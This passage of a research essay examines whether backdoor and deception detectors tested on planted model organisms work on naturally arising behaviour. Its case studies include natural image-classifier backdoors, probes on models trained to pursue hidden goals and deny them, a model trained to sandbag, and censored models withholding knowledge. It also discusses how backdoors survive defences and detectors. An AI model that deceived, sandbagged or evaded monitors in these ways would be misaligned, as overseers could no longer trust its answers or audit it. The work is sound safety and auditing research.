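Different reasoning behaviours seem mostly separate. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports mostly distinct directions for behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. But the models in that study had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so they are not clean examples of natural emergence. The comparison also doesn't show how far these directions overlap with those for ordinary skills.

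There is less evidence for entanglement in natural cases than its role in the theoretical argument suggests. The cases do show that an ability can be easy to switch on and still share components with other skills, so successful steering is not evidence against entanglement.

### The selection problem

Researchers have studied only the natural cases they could find. This probably makes natural structure look simpler than it is, because most search methods work best on abilities that are linearly accessible or that appear after a small change.

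The effect can be large. Suppose a model has 100 latent abilities, 30 of which are accessible along a single direction. A method that finds 90% of those 30 and 5% of the other 70 would find 27 of the first group and 3 or 4 of the second. Nearly nine in ten of the known abilities would then be accessible along a single direction, compared with three in ten of all the model's latent abilities.

Each of the cases above depended on a special advantage. Nanda and colleagues chose a network small enough to analyse by hand. The research on reasoning started from models in which training had already brought the ability out. Xiao and Aranguri needed the preference data and the pre-DPO model, and they say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive family of open models that comes with both. Their method also assumes that behaviours correspond to directions, and people still had to recognize which patterns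 were worrying. To find natural backdoors in image classifiers, researchers likewise have to decide in advance what form of input change to search for.

Planted models partly avoid this problem, because researchers decide what to hide before they know whether a tool will find it. Researchers can also choose a natural ability to look for in advance. Park and colleagues chose the missing combination of size and colour before training began, so they could have reported a failure if no intervention had worked. But this requires control over the training data and a good idea of which ability might emerge. Researchers have neither when they examine most large language models.

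## Evidence from running one detector on planted and natural cases

The most direct test of whether a tool's success on planted cases carries over to natural ones is to run it on both and compare the scores. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, where the tools mostly did worse on the natural cases. Such comparisons are still rare for language models, and in the clearest of them the planted cases were harder.

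### Natural backdoors in image classifiers

A natural backdoor is a fixed input change that reliably flips the output of a model trained on clean data, even though a person would still recognize the original. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such backdoors in 56 models that other people had trained normally and put online. The simplest kind of trigger is a patch on the image:

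x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, δ is a pattern, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and m is a mask that controls where the pattern appears. Pixels keep their original colour where m is 0 and take the pattern's colour where m is 1.

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses a patch, adds it to some of the training images and gives those images the wrong label. Tao and colleagues instead searched unmodified models for a mask and pattern that already worked as a trigger. Their search penalized large triggers, and they rejected any trigger larger than the corresponding planted one.

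One natural trigger covered 0.9% of the image and made an ordinary classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. The natural trigger may be smaller because it was found by searching for an efficient patch, while an attacker can choose almost any patch and train the model to respond to it.

Before searching the normal models, Tao and colleagues checked their detectors on models with planted backdoors. Most of the recovered triggers resembled the planted ones, but for two kinds of attack they looked quite different and still worked. The search may have found a natural backdoor there instead. If so, researchers can plant a backdoor in a model and still not know every backdoor it contains.

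### What 65 against 315 means

The new detectors found 315 natural backdoors in the normal models. Three scanners that other researchers had built for planted backdoors found 24, 53 and 65. These scanners found only patches, whereas the new detectors also looked for triggers that change the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a photographic filter. Much of the gap may come from the kinds of trigger each tool covers. We also can't treat 65 out of 315 as a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural backdoors the models contain.

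Existing tools worked better on text. Tao and colleagues used two methods designed to recover planted trigger words and found natural backdoors in all 14 text classifiers they examined. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped about 90% of the classifications.

Some of the natural backdoors may not fit the definition. "Composite" triggers replace half of one picture with half of another, combining a car with an aeroplane, for example. They succeeded 99.95% of the time on one group of models, but it is doubtful that a person would always give the combined picture its original label. A planted attack that slightly warps the image had no real counterpart among the natural backdoors, since the best warps that Tao and colleagues could find worked only about 32% of the time on average.

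Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Triggers built using three classifiers with different architectures usually worked more than 70% of the time on five other classifiers trained on the same pictures. Tao and colleagues suspect that the models learned the same superficial features, which are correlated with a particular class. Changing the architecture or the training settings weakened some triggers but rarely disabled them. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the experiment did not compare models trained on different data.

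### Why some defences fail on natural backdoors

Tao and colleagues also tried defences designed for planted backdoors. Two of these bear directly on whether natural structure is separable and dormant.

Activation Clustering splits the activations for each class into two groups and measures how far apart the groups are. If a planted trigger produces unusual activations, the images containing it should form their own group. Images with natural triggers did not separate this way.

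Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. After pruning, Tao and colleagues still found natural patch triggers that worked about as well as before. They attribute this to natural backdoors exploiting features the model uses on ordinary images. This supports the suspicion that natural structure is more entangled than planted structure.

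However, the same defences also fail on many planted backdoors. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested them in *BaDExpert* against twelve planted attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Fine-pruning failed against nine. Activation Clustering's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 1.00. So planted structure is not always separable or confined to idle neurons either.

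The form of the trigger probably cannot explain the whole difference in detection between planted and natural triggers. STRIP, another defence, overlays clean images on a suspicious one and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, as it should if the suspicious image contains a trigger. Xie and colleagues found that STRIP detected a simple planted patch with an AUROC of 0.99. Tao and colleagues found that it adequately protected only 3 of 20 models against natural triggers confined to part of the image. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and models.

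Natural backdoors can also cause false alarms, because a scanner that finds one may report a clean model as compromised. *EX-RAY* (2021) presents a method for distinguishing natural backdoors from planted ones. Discarding the natural ones improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41% and another by 25%. *EX-RAY* also reports that planted backdoors were easier to repair than natural ones.

### The BaDExpert comparison

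Xie and colleagues then scored their own detector on both kinds of backdoor. It tries to separate the backdoor from the model's normal abilities. They take a copy of the suspect model and fine-tune it gently on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets much of its normal skill but keeps the backdoor, so they call it a backdoor expert. They fine-tune another copy on correct labels, which tends to weaken the backdoor and preserve the normal skill. For an input x that the suspect model assigns to class y, the score is

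score(x) = P_clean(y | x) / P_expert(y | x)

where P_clean and P_expert are the probabilities that the correctly trained copy and the backdoor expert give to y. A low score is suspicious, because it means that the answer depends on the part of the model that survived the wrong labels.

They expected natural backdoors to be hard to detect with this method. If a backdoor arises from the features a model uses for its normal work, destroying the normal skill should also destroy the backdoor, leaving the expert nothing to detect. They also deliberately tied some planted backdoors to normal skills. In an "all-to-all" attack, for example, the trigger makes the model assign every image to the class next to its true one, so the model has to recognize the image before it can give the wrong answer.

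| Backdoor (CIFAR-10) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Twelve standard planted attacks, average | 0.990 |
| Hardest of the twelve | 0.961 |
| Planted all-to-all attack | 0.955 |
| Natural backdoor | 0.923 |

On a traffic-sign dataset, the detector averaged 1.000 across seven planted attacks and scored 0.928 on the natural backdoor. It still worked fairly well on natural backdoors, but the drop is larger than it looks, because on CIFAR-10 the chance of ranking a random pair of clean and triggered images incorrectly rose from about 1% for planted attacks to nearly 8% for natural backdoors.

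Xie and colleagues were only partly right about why to expect difficulty, because the natural backdoors depended less on normal skill than their argument implied. Training on wrong labels cut the CIFAR-10 model's normal accuracy from 94% to 45%, but the natural trigger's success rate fell only from 99% to 95%. On traffic signs, it fell from 99% to 83%. Another possible explanation is that such gentle fine-tuning mostly disrupted the final classification and left the low-level features alone, in which case the backdoor could survive even if it shared those features with normal skills.

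A planted backdoor can also be harder to detect than a natural one. When Xie and colleagues optimized new triggers to evade their detector, its average AUROC fell to 0.87 for one planted backdoor and 0.58 for another. There is only one natural result for each image dataset, so we cannot tell how typical the natural result of 0.92 is.

### Are natural backdoors latent capabilities?

A natural backdoor is more like a hidden behaviour than a capability, because the classifier can already label a picture "bird" and the trigger only makes it apply that label to the wrong pictures. It isn't clear that any dormant structure underlies this behaviour. The model may have no switch like a password lock, and the trigger may just push its ordinary features to an unusual extreme.

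One would expect a universal adversarial perturbation to work this way. Such a perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but draw two distinctions. Universal perturbations have to be nearly invisible and need not produce any particular wrong answer, whereas a backdoor trigger can be conspicuous and has a chosen target. Both distinctions concern what researchers allow in their search, and neither establishes that the network processes the two kinds of pattern differently. Most of the image triggers are therefore probably closer to universal perturbations than to latent capabilities.

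The model may have learned from real reviews to associate the word "tomatoes" with bad films. If so, ordinary training produced the association without anyone intending it, which makes this case much closer to the hidden behaviours that safety researchers worry about.

If natural backdoors are mostly adversarial perturbations, the fall from 0.99 to 0.92 reflects how well a detector recognizes manipulated images, and is a poor estimate of how much worse an auditing tool would do on natural abilities than on planted ones. There would also be no proper negative control, since all 56 normal models had at least one natural backdoor. The Activation Clustering result is still relevant because it shows that the same kind of output can come with very different activations, depending on whether the model was trained to respond to the trigger.

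### Lie detectors for language models

Most evaluations of detectors for language models use only planted cases or only natural ones. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, for example, were tested only on planted cases. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested the same probe-training method on both planted lies and lies that developers' own training had produced.

They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the assistant said something it should know to be false. In a typical case, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then claims to have answered accurately. To test a new conversation, they can add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare two possible replies:

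score = probe("Yes") − probe("No")

The subtraction removes any tendency of the topic itself to raise or lower the score.

The planted cases were eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from denials of goals the model did not have. The natural cases came from six models by Chinese developers, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. An AI judge labeled their answers to 90 questions as truthful or deceptive.

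The probes' AUROC on the planted models ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. On the political answers, all four probe designs scored at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. One would expect the opposite pattern if planting made structure unusually easy to read.

This result should be read cautiously because the two sides used different models and different lies. True and false political answers differ in content and probably in style, whereas denials of hidden goals look much the same whether true or false. The researchers also discarded political answers that the judge rated between clearly truthful and clearly deceptive, which should make the remaining ones easier to separate.

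Censorship is also natural only in the sense that the people testing the probes did not plant it. The developers appear to have trained it in on purpose. The harmful compliance in OLMo 2 would be a better natural case because it emerged by accident.

### Whether the planted models are really lying

The planted cases also have a problem, because a model that does not believe it has a hidden goal is not lying when it denies having one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then built models whose written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of these models.

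The lowest score, 0.63, came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model did not believe it had this goal when they asked. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. A detector can therefore score poorly on a planted model because the planting failed.

The choice of detector also matters a lot. Cooney and colleagues earlier tested three simpler detectors on 13 models, including these seven. The detectors' median AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 when a prompt told the original models to lie. The better results in *Telling FIBS* suggest that much of this drop came from weak detectors. Comparing planted and natural lies with the simpler detectors might have given quite different results.

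The eighth planted model has a trigger. When the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally for users on the free tier. With the business prompt, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials, at a false-positive rate of 2%. With the free-tier prompt, which leaves the goal dormant, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users does not believe it has the goal.

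### Knowledge that developers suppressed

Censored models also provide a test of elicitation. They sometimes answer sensitive questions correctly, so they have knowledge that they usually withhold. This knowledge is a good example of a latent capability. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses two Qwen3 models to test methods that earlier researchers had mostly tried on models with planted knowledge.

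Some methods that had worked on planted models did not work on the censored models. One of them has the model write the user's next message, because training may have taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. The resulting answers were less honest than those from ordinary questioning. Sparse autoencoders had also helped expose hidden objectives in planted models, but in the censored models most of the features they found just reflected the words in the text.

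Other methods worked well. Fine-tuning one model on general examples of honesty, none about the censored subjects, raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. Even fine-tuning on ordinary chat data helped in some cases, much as a little fine-tuning can unlock a password-locked model.

Casademunt and colleagues argue that planted models may be poor proxies for natural dishonesty, and the failures fit that view. But their planted results come from earlier papers on other models, and at least one failure has a simpler explanation. When asked to write the user's message, the smaller Qwen3 model tended to stop after a few words, before it could reveal anything.

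## What a result on planted models permits us to infer

Researchers who test a tool on planted models draw three kinds of conclusion about natural ones. They may conclude that the tool will work on natural models because it succeeded on planted ones, that it won't because it failed, or that it can handle whatever ordinary training produces because it succeeded on an especially hard planted model. Each conclusion depends on a different assumption about how planted and natural models compare.

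### What a success shows

A tool that finds a planted behaviour has passed a positive control. It can detect at least one signal of this kind, so if it later finds nothing in another model, a basic fault in the tool is less likely to be the reason. But passing the control does not establish how often the tool would detect abilities that emerge naturally.

If a tool finds the planted behaviour in 30 of 33 models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate (sensitivity) is about 76% to 97%. With 300 successes in 330 models, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 94%. Both intervals apply only to models whose behaviour was planted in the same way as in the ones tested. Testing more of these models makes the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to a model in which nobody planted anything.

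This matters most when a scan finds nothing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous latent ability, and a tool raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 800, clearing 760. If its sensitivity is 91%, it also clears 18 of the 200, so 18 of the 778 cleared models have the ability, or about 2%. If its sensitivity is only 20%, it clears 160 of the 200, and about 17% of the cleared models have the ability. The auditor's estimate before the scan was 20%, so in this second case a clean result changes it very little.

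In general, the probability that the ability is present after a clean scan is

P = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability before the scan, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate.

These figures are illustrative. The 91% matches how often an AI agent with the activation difference lens and five prompts identified at least the general topic of a model's narrow fine-tuning. The 20% comes from Tao and colleagues, who found 315 natural backdoors, of which the best older scanner also found 65. That share, roughly 20%, is not a true detection rate. The other two numbers are invented.

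The calculation still shows that an auditor most needs to know the scan's sensitivity to natural abilities, which no number of tests on planted models can measure directly. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% would move the two answers only to about 3% and 19%. For a clean scan to bring the probability down to 5%, the sensitivity has to be at least 80%. An auditor who thinks sensitivities of 91% and 20% are equally likely should put the probability at about 10% after a clean scan.

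### When a failure rules a tool out

It seems safer to draw conclusions from a tool's failure than from its success. If a tool cannot find a simple structure that researchers planted, it will presumably do no better on a complicated one. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues go a little further, saying that methods which cannot recover accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. They call this a worst-case analysis, which is confusing because the argument works only if their small networks are easier to analyze than large ones.

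The argument fails when the planted model lacks something that the tool relies on. Lindner and colleagues concede in an appendix that some methods might depend on features that real models have and compiled ones do not. For example, circuits in language models often make certain words slightly more or less likely, and RASP programs cannot express this. A tool designed to trace such small changes would find few of them in a compiled network.

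InterpBench has the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on it, because its networks are too small and have too few features for the results to mean much. Unusually small gradients may also have handicapped some of the tools they did test. So their claim that failure on InterpBench predicts failure elsewhere is too strong, though it may hold for many tools.

Before discarding a tool that finds nothing in a planted model, researchers should check that the model has what the tool needs, for instance by measuring its gradients. They should also confirm that the planting worked, which is simple with a password-locked model because they can enter the password and grade the answers. If the model passes both checks, the tool's failure is fairly strong evidence against it.

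### Planted models as a worst case

Researchers sometimes make a planted model difficult on purpose, hoping that a tool that works on it will also work on natural models. *Three types of model organism*, a post by Francis Rhys Ward, distinguishes this use from two others. The table lists the three types and the inference each best supports.

| Type | Purpose | Examples | Inference about natural models |
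|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | To make a safety technique's job as hard as possible | Password-locked models, sleeper agents | A technique that succeeds here will succeed there, if the planted model really is harder |
| Natural | To see what plausible changes to realistic training produce | Emergent misalignment, models trained to make their reasoning look good to a monitor | The failure could arise in practice |
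| Constructed | To build a model with the feared property and study how it behaves | Models trained to scheme, models trained on false facts | Models with this property may behave similarly, especially if several independently built ones agree |

"Natural" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, because researchers still intervene in the training. In emergent misalignment, for example, they choose bad examples from a narrow domain but do not intend the broad misbehaviour that follows.

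Ward writes that, with worst-case models, the hope is that the real problem will be strictly easier than the planted one. One commenter objected that relying on such a hope is a poor attitude to security, and another argued that a planted model can show that a failure is possible but never that it is impossible. Ward replied that the method requires good reasons, not just hope, for thinking the planted model is harder.

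Such reasons are difficult to find because a model can be harder in one respect and easier in another. Sleeper agents, which Ward lists as a stress test for alignment training, are hard for safety training but were easy for Anthropic's probe. A password-locked model is hard to unlock by guessing prompts but often easy to unlock by fine-tuning.

Making the planted behaviour weaker does not necessarily help either. In the earlier worked example, a natural signal of 4 units that shared its direction with ordinary activity gave a probe an AUROC of about 0.81. A planted signal of only 2 units that did not share its direction would give Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. The planted signal is easier to detect despite being half as strong, because entanglement with ordinary activity made the natural one difficult to detect.

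A tool would deserve more trust on natural models if researchers had optimized the planted model to defeat it and failed, because ordinary training presumably does not optimize against auditing tools. This would still not be proof, since the researchers might have missed a difficulty that natural training produces by accident.

A tool that fails a test on a planted model may still be useful on natural models. Failure is grounds for ruling the tool out only if the planted model is easier than the natural one in the respect that matters, and success is grounds for relying on it only if the planted model is harder in that respect. One planted model cannot meet both conditions for the same tool, so researchers should decide before the test which of these conclusions they want to be able to draw.

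Ward advises building constructed models through several independent training pipelines. If the models agree, their shared behaviour is less likely to be an artifact of any one pipeline. This is good advice, but the existing results look worse by that standard, because tools have given very different results on the same behaviour planted in different ways.

A June 2026 post, *on model organisms 1*, compares AuditBench models and sleeper agents to the disease models of biology, such as mice bred to develop cancer. These mice are typically young and healthy apart from the tumour, whereas human patients are often old and have weak immune systems. A treatment that works in the mice may therefore fail in people, even if mice and people are otherwise similar enough. Similarly, a planted model can be an ordinary language model in most respects but have a version of the problem that differs in important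 ways from the one that emerges naturally.

### When the label itself is uncertain

All three inferences assume that researchers know what they planted, which is doubtful for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

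Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction between kinds of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Smith and colleagues think that password-locked and backdoored models are probably more like the opossum, because these models have learned to respond to a cue and need not represent what the user will believe.

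If a backdoored model only responds automatically to a trigger, we can't infer from a detector's result on that model how well it would catch strategic deception. A detector that catches the triggered response may miss strategic deception. Researchers could also reject a good detector of strategic deception because it failed on a backdoored model.

Prompting a model to deceive brings other problems. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, with descriptions of its own posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users. The model may have treated the scenario as fiction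 and not intended to fool anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini probably came to believe the prompt, so its false answers about its identity would be mistakes rather than lies.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by fine-tuning a known belief into a model, but concluded that this mostly shifts the difficulty to checking whether the fine-tuning worked. Training on invented documents does not always implant a belief, and the tests for whether it has are much the same as those for a belief that nobody planted. Training the model to conceal the belief makes checking harder, because the better the model conceals it, the less evidence researchers have that it is there. A possible solution is to plant beliefs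 that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model may refuse to reveal what it believes about a user's gender but still adapt its answers to that belief.

Labels for capabilities are much more reliable. If a model solves a programming problem when given the password, then it can solve that problem, regardless of any beliefs it has. The criticism therefore applies mainly to tools for detecting lies, goals and beliefs, and much less to tools for detecting hidden skills.

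Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple planted cases work on strategic deception. They do not claim that the detectors will fail. They also point out that a detector would carry over only if some consistent mechanism operates whenever a model deceives. As an extreme counterexample, they imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, in which nothing distinguishes the deceptive answers from the others.

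Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way to reveal a threat from another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one emerges separately from its search through possible moves. A natural latent ability could conceivably be like this. An auditor could then observe the ability in the model's behaviour, but a probe would have no single structure to find, however well it had worked on planted models.

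### The case for planted models

Planted models are still useful despite these limits, because they are the only cases in which researchers can fix the right answer in advance. Lindner and colleagues compare doing interpretability research without them to trying to invent a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Researchers can establish labels for a few natural cases afterwards, but this usually takes other tools or a lot of manual work.

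Gupta and colleagues point out that planted models also allow controlled comparisons. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, were able to plant one behaviour in several ways while holding its strength roughly constant, which is impossible with a behaviour that has emerged only once. Much of the best evidence about the weaknesses of planted models has come from experiments on them.

A planted model does not have to resemble a natural one in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a similar debate in biology. One view is that an animal standing in for another species only has to match it in the processes relevant to the study. The philosopher Lorenzo Sartori argues that scientists have to justify the accuracy of each claim separately, because using a model organism does not make every result trustworthy. By this standard, a password-locked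 model could be a good stand-in for some latent abilities and a poor one for others.

Planted backdoors are also real examples of deliberate tampering, which is a reason to test on them, but they are only part of the security problem. Tao and colleagues note that attackers can exploit natural backdoors just as they exploit planted ones. A scanner that finds only planted backdoors would leave the natural ones available to attackers.

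### How to get more from a test

Several changes would make results on planted models more informative, and researchers have already tried most of them.

The most important step is to vary how the planted models are made. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool across several behaviours, training objectives, data sources and base models, and not treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself. They suggest including distilled students of DPO-trained models, which are hard cases that take few resources to make, and models with integrated training where developers have released the necessary data. Mixing unrelated text into the training data is not a reliable substitute for integrated training.

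Developers could also tune a tool on models planted by some methods and test it on models planted by others. The drop in performance would roughly show how much the tool depends on the planting method. This would discourage auditors from using the most flattering number, though it would not measure the tool's sensitivity to natural abilities. For example, activation oracles identified 41% of the planted behaviours in directly trained models overall, but 11% in models with integrated training. With the same starting probability and false-alarm rate as before, a clean scan would lower the probability from 20% to 13% using the first figure, but only to 19% using the second.

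Researchers should also match the strength of the behaviour across the models they compare, and report it. Szablewski and colleagues consider this a minimum standard. In their experiments, the more frequent behaviours also tended to be easier to read, but the behaviours differed in other ways too, so frequency may not have been the reason. They propose training each behaviour at several strengths to find out.

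The planted models themselves need checking. Wang and colleagues recommend confirming that the behaviour disappears without its trigger, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations look normal on unrelated material. They prefer DPO to SFT for planting behaviours because it damages the model less. In their medical models, for instance, DPO preserved more of the original model's medical accuracy for all three planted biases.

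A tool should also have to find more than ordinary conversation with the model does. Wang and colleagues gave an AI auditor conversational access to their medical models, then added one of three tools that use the models' internals. All three tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale when the bias concerned age. With conversation alone, the auditor did much better on models that openly mentioned the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Researchers who do not measure this baseline may credit a tool with finding something that the model would have revealed anyway.

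Tests should include a condition in which the auditor has no earlier version of the model because, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, many of the most advanced models have no natural reference model. A tool that needs a reference model may still be useful to the developer, who can keep copies from throughout training, but of little use to an outside auditor.

Finally, researchers can make the conditions of training more realistic. Biologists have faced a similar choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standardized laboratory animals make experiments easier to control and repeat but can represent other organisms less well, so some researchers now re-expose laboratory mice to microbes. *on model organisms 1* points out that AI researchers have an advantage. If they suspect that a real training process causes a problem, they can run something close to it again, given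 enough money and effort. Xiao and Aranguri did this when they reran a stage of OLMo 2's training to find the source of its harmful compliance.
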